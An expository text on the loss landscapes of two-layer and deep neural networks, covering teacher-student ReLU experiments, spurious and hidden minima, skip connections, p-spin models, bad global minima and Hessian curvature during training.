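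### One unit pointing the wrong way

At the width-6 minimum, five of the six student units each align closely with a different teacher unit, with a cosine of 0.95 between their weight vectors. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher unit, with a cosine of −0.77. The other five each lean slightly towards that teacher unit, by 0.31, and together they make up for the sixth unit's component of −0.60 in that direction.

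The identity max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2 helps explain why this arrangement is stable. It splits the network's output into a sum of absolute values and a linear function of x, and the linear part depends only on the sum of the weight vectors. At the width-6 minimum, the student's weight vectors have nearly the same sum as the teacher's, and the mismatch in the linear part accounts for only about 0.0005 of the loss of 0.025. If the sixth unit alone reversed direction, the two sums would no longer nearly match.

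Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found that the minima of wider networks follow the same pattern. They call a student unit anti-aligned if it points away from its teacher unit, and sort the minima by the number of anti-aligned units. The correctly aligned units compensate for the anti-aligned ones, which removes the gradient that would otherwise turn the anti-aligned units round. Minima with the same number of anti-aligned units form a family with its own fixed loss, so the final losses of many runs cluster at a few discrete values.

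To calculate these values, Huang and colleagues describe the student by its overlaps, the inner products of its weight vectors with one another and with the teacher's. For Gaussian inputs, these overlaps obey a closed set of equations that does not involve N. A student and teacher with 17 units each have 442 overlaps, but if all anti-aligned units behave alike and all aligned units behave alike, eleven numbers determine them all. Solving for these numbers gives the loss of each family, and the predicted losses match the values at which the simulated runs end.

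Huang and colleagues then integrated the equations from 10,000 random starts with a teacher of width 17:

| Anti-aligned units | K = 17 | K = 18 | K = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The first column almost exactly matches the shares expected if each of the 17 units independently ended up the wrong way round with probability 1/9: 13.5%, 28.7%, 28.7%, 17.9% and 7.8%. Huang and colleagues do not propose this rule, and the probability varies with width. Applied to Safran and Shamir's results, the rule gives about 4% per unit at width 10 and 13% at width 20. The failure rate may climb so fast because a wider network has more units that can go wrong and each is more likely to do so.

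The same numbers give the relative sizes of the basins of attraction. There are 17 ways to choose one anti-aligned unit, so a single minimum with one such unit attracts about an eighth as many starting points as a single global minimum. Each further anti-aligned unit reduces the number of starting points by a factor of about eight.

### What extra units change

Adding one unit to the student removes the minima in which a single unit is anti-aligned. Huang and colleagues found no stable solution of this kind at K = 18, and no run ended in one. This happens because adding an inactive unit to a spurious minimum of the narrower network leaves the loss unchanged but opens new directions, some of which lead downhill. In simulations, small random disturbances of the weights died out at K = 17, but the student with an extra unit moved away from the old minimum.

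Minima with two or more anti-aligned units still exist in networks with one extra unit. They are new arrangements in which the extra unit is active, so adding an inactive unit to a known minimum does not produce them. Even so, adding the extra unit raises the share of runs that reach the global minimum from 13% to 59%.

The paper gives conflicting success rates for networks with two extra units. Its count by family gives 99.63%, but its comparison of training methods gives 77.50% for ordinary gradient descent. The higher figure agrees better with Safran and Shamir, who found no failures in 1,000 runs at these widths. A variant that also trains the output weights succeeds in 99.48% of runs.

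Most of these results carry over to other ways of training. Huang and colleagues show that online stochastic gradient descent with a vanishing learning rate follows the same equations as gradient flow. If the student's weight vectors must stay perpendicular and keep a fixed length, the aligned units cannot grow to compensate, so the families above cannot exist. Even without these minima, training under this constraint did not converge within the 12 million steps that Huang and colleagues allowed.

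Some neural network minima are just as hard to reach as those of random losses. *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani, 2023) compares infinite families of minima for networks with N inputs and N units. In some families the loss falls in proportion to 1/N, and gradient methods find these spurious minima. In others, called hidden, the loss approaches 1/2 − 1/π, or about 0.18, and standard gradient methods never reach the minima. At N = 100, the leading terms of the paper's formulas give a loss of about 0.14 for a hidden minimum and 0.003 for one that gradient descent finds. The Hessian spectra of the two kinds agree up to corrections of order 1/√N, so the curvature at a minimum is a poor guide to whether a random start will reach it.

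### Why these minima differ from those of random losses

In a random loss, spurious minima lie at the equator, their number grows exponentially with N, and gradient flow from a random start reaches almost none of them. In the ReLU networks, the number of units limits the number of families of minima. At width 17, every minimum has 17! (about 4 × 10¹⁴) copies that compute the same function, because the student's units can appear in any order.

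These minima also contain a lot of information about the teacher, and they are not spurious if judged by their overlap with the signal. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved that at any local minimum where the student's output weights are non-negative, every active student unit lies in the subspace that the teacher's weight vectors span. With 10,000 input dimensions and a teacher of width 17, a student at such a minimum therefore ignores all 9,983 irrelevant dimensions.

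The proof is for the population loss. With a limited number of examples, sampling noise can add spurious minima that the population loss does not have, as it does in phase retrieval.

### Minima that no extra width removes

Widening the student does not always remove spurious minima, although the experiments with one or two extra units suggest that enough width would. Zimmermann and colleagues proved this with a teacher of three units in two input dimensions, whose weight vectors point at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. With this teacher, the population loss has a spurious minimum for every student width of three or more. The paper's proofs came largely from language models, and the proof assistant Lean has checked all its results.

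The minimum survives because the additional units duplicate existing ones. Zimmermann and colleagues start from the minimum at width three and split one unit into several with the same direction, sharing its weight among them. If the unit is suitable, turning the parts in different directions does not lower the loss, so the wider network is again at a local minimum. By contrast, they prove that in three or more input dimensions, a local minimum with an inactive unit always fits the teacher exactly, because otherwise the unit could turn freely to a direction in which growing lowers the loss.

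In two input dimensions, a student with positive output weights has at most 2K* distinct directions at any critical point, where K* is the teacher's width. For a teacher of width three, even a student with a thousand units has at most six distinct directions, so extra units mostly duplicate existing ones.

Changing the architecture can remove the spurious minima in cases where extra width cannot. A linear skip connection adds a learned term b·x to the network's output. Then b alone can correct any linear mismatch between student and teacher, so the units only have to fit the absolute values |w·x|/2. Since |w·x| is the same for w and −w, a unit that points in exactly the wrong direction fits as well as one that points in the right direction.

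Zimmermann and colleagues proved that with such a connection and K ≥ K*, every local minimum with non-negative student output weights fits the teacher exactly. The theorem requires the teacher's output weights to be positive and its weight vectors to lie in a common plane, so it doesn't cover the 17 perpendicular units above. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the common-plane condition is unnecessary, but their proof relies on the order of directions around a circle, which has no counterpart in higher dimensions.

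For a finite data set, the result is weaker because it excludes only bad minima that are the lowest point within a ball of fixed radius, and only if the inputs approximate a Gaussian distribution well enough. The theorems also do not show how often gradient descent reaches the minimum that remains however much the network is widened, or how long gradient descent takes with a skip connection.

### Teachers that are hard to imitate

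Perpendicular teacher units with equal output weights are a special case. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, varied the teacher and measured how often gradient flow reaches a loss below 10⁻¹⁸. Their networks have output weights of both signs, and each unit has a bias, a constant added to w·x before the ReLU. They compared three kinds of teacher:

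- units as different from one another as possible, half of them with output weight +1 and half with −1;
- units with random directions, random signs and no bias;
- units within a narrow cone of directions, all with output weight +1.

In almost all settings, students learned teachers with the most diverse units best and those with similar units worst. They succeeded less often as the teacher widened from 2 to 16 units, and more often as the input dimension rose from 2 to 16. The ranking of teachers was similar for two smooth activation functions.

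With finite data, training can fail in a way that cannot happen with the population loss for Gaussian inputs. A unit's kink, the boundary between inputs that activate it and inputs that don't, can move beyond all the data points. The unit is then either inactive on every example or active on every example and therefore linear on the data. Similar teacher units with the same sign push many student units' kinks beyond the data. Diverse teacher units more often lead to interior minima, where all the student units are still in use.

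Sandbrink and colleagues used this diagnosis to improve training. A student unit that starts with the wrong output sign tends to turn away from its teacher unit and drift out of bounds. They used a higher learning rate for the output weights and a lower one for the biases, so that the sign could change before the unit drifted away. This raised success rates, but the Adam optimiser did not.

Inactive units can create spurious local minima even when a linear function can separate the two classes. For every finite data set of this kind, *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) constructs a two-layer ReLU network at a local minimum with a loss above 1/2. On at least half of the examples, every unit is inactive, and the network classifies the others with enough margin that they contribute no gradient. In another example from the paper,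 stochastic gradient descent ends in a spurious local minimum with high probability if the network is small, and in a global one if it is large.

### Deep networks as random polynomials

Far less is certain about deep networks, except for deep linear networks, whose units have no non-linearity. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, cites proofs that all local minima of deep linear networks are global under certain conditions on the loss and the layer widths. No comparable theorem covers deep ReLU networks in general.

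Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to fill the gap with the p-spin loss. In a ReLU network with H layers of weights, the output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. A path contributes its input times the product of the H weights along it if all the units on the path are active, and nothing otherwise. The output is therefore a polynomial of degree H in the weights, with terms that switch on and off. To turn it into a random polynomial, Choromanska and colleagues assumed the following:

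- Every path has its own independent Gaussian input, although in a real network the same input feeds many paths.
- All paths are active with the same probability, independently of the inputs.
- The network is redundant, so a small set of distinct weights can replace the full set.
- Every product of H distinct weights appears equally often.
- The weights lie on a sphere.

Up to constants, the loss is then the pure p-spin loss with p = H, and its dimension is the H-th root of the number of paths. For example, a network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 20,100 weights and a million paths. The corresponding p-spin loss is a random cubic in 100 dimensions with a million independent coefficients, whereas each example gives the network only 100 input values.

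Choromanska and colleagues concluded from the layers of critical points in the p-spin loss that the low minima of large networks lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum. They conjectured that stochastic gradient descent reaches this band and that all the minima in it generalise well. They reported similar behaviour in simulations of real networks, where different runs of a large network ended with similar test errors, while small networks sometimes ended at poor minima. They described some of their assumptions as possibly unrealistic.

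The model does not support these conclusions well. The layers are not yet visible in a random cubic with N = 100. The model also has no signal, so it cannot explain why some minima generalise and others do not.

Other objections are that the model does not match real networks. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), the Hessians of trained networks have several large outliers and many eigenvalues near zero, while the p-spin loss predicts a semicircular distribution of eigenvalues. The paper also questions whether the number of minima matters for algorithms that run for less than exponential time. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020) repeats the derivation for activation functions other than ReLU and obtains the same complexity. In practice the choice of activation function affects training, so the model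 leaves out something that affects training in real networks.

### Whether training stops at a high loss

Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018) made a more direct test in *Comparing Dynamics*, comparing the training of real networks with descent on a p-spin loss. They trained four networks, with between 60,000 and about 300 million weights, on standard image data sets, using stochastic gradient descent at a constant learning rate. One was ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. In each case the loss first stayed almost constant, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and finally came close to zero. Descent on a p-spin loss instead levels off above the lowest energy.

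Baity-Jesi and colleagues also measured how far the weights move between a waiting time and a later time. In the p-spin loss, aging appears as a plateau in this distance, as if the system were confined for a while. The networks also slowed down with age while the loss was falling, but without a plateau. When the loss was near zero, they stopped slowing down, and the weights wandered at a rate set mainly by gradient noise.

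The slowdown alone does not imply barriers between minima. The simplest of the four networks, with one hidden layer of 10,000 units, also slowed down, although theory suggests that a network this wide has no barriers. Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slow descent to a growing number of flat directions. The flow near the equator in the matrix-tensor model is slow for a related reason.

The same network with only 10 hidden units behaved like a glass. Its loss on CIFAR-10 stopped falling well above zero, and the distance curves developed a plateau. Baity-Jesi and colleagues conjecture a transition between a hard phase for small networks and an easy phase for large ones. This fits the results for ReLU students, where a few extra units are often enough to avoid the traps. A run that reaches zero loss shows only that this algorithm avoided bad minima from this starting point, and there may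 be bad minima elsewhere.

### Perfect fits that generalise poorly

A network can also reach zero training loss and still predict new examples badly. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced such networks on purpose. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of the pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network to fit these labels, then continued training it on the original images with the correct labels.

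The networks usually reached 100% training accuracy whichever way they started, but their test accuracy could differ by as much as 40 percentage points. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the average test accuracies were:

| Training on the correct labels | From a random start | After random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
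| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With augmentation and the penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

After training on random labels, plain stochastic gradient descent changed the weights by only about 21% of their size, compared with 95% from a random start. It restored the fit with the smallest available change and stayed near the bad starting point. When augmentation, the penalty and momentum were used together, the weights moved much farther.

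The final networks make no training errors, so the loss does not drive the optimiser away from them. They are not spurious minima for the purposes of optimisation, and they still do better on test data than random guessing, which would give 10% accuracy. They resemble the minima of phase retrieval in that they fit the data well but match the truth poorly. In phase retrieval, however, a random start can end at such a point, whereas networks trained from independent random starts tend to generalise about equally well. Liu and colleagues had to choose the start deliberately, although they did not need the correct labels to do so.

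Augmentation and the penalty change the loss, so a bad minimum of the original loss may not be a minimum of the new one. Momentum changes only the steps, yet it also undid most of the damage, which suggests that plain gradient descent has more trouble escaping bad minima than other methods do.

### Measurements on large networks

Nobody appears to have counted the minima of a large network or measured what share of initializations would lead to a bad one. Recent studies instead follow the curvature along a single training path, and few do this for large networks. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that most studies stop at about 10 million parameters, because calculating the largest Hessian eigenvalue requires many compute-intensive Hessian-vector products.

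The largest Hessian eigenvalue at a minimum matters because training uses finite steps. Along a direction with curvature c, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If c exceeds 2/η, the distance grows and plain gradient descent leaves the minimum. With η = 0.01, gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum with a curvature above 200. Gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps, has no such limit, so it can be trapped in minima that a real training run would leave.

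Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, found that language models typically train close to such a stability limit, whose form depends on the batch size. They also found that a quadratic approximation of the loss around intermediate checkpoints predicted the course of training over windows of up to 10% of the run. Training within such a window can therefore be predicted without considering separate valleys, but the approximation contains no information about minima farther away.

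The noise in a run's steps also affects where it ends. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that large noise tends to lead to wide basins and small noise to deeper regions with lower loss. Lower training loss is useful in pre-training, but we cannot tell from this trade-off whether any basin is a trap.

*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) looks for the BBP transition in the weights, starting with a linear student and a rank-one teacher. Each step of size η shrinks the random initial weights by a factor of 1 − η and adds a little of the teacher's matrix. For a square weight matrix with initial entries of the usual size, the signal separates from the random bulk once the initial weights have shrunk by half, which takes seven steps at η = 0.1. If the steps are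 too large or the initial weights too random, the signal may never separate.

Park and colleagues report the same pattern in deep networks trained on real data, where the step size and the initial randomness together predict whether training succeeds. Their transition is in the weight matrix, not in the Hessian at a critical point, so it can show that a network has begun to learn the signal but not whether a failed run ended in a minimum or just moved too slowly.
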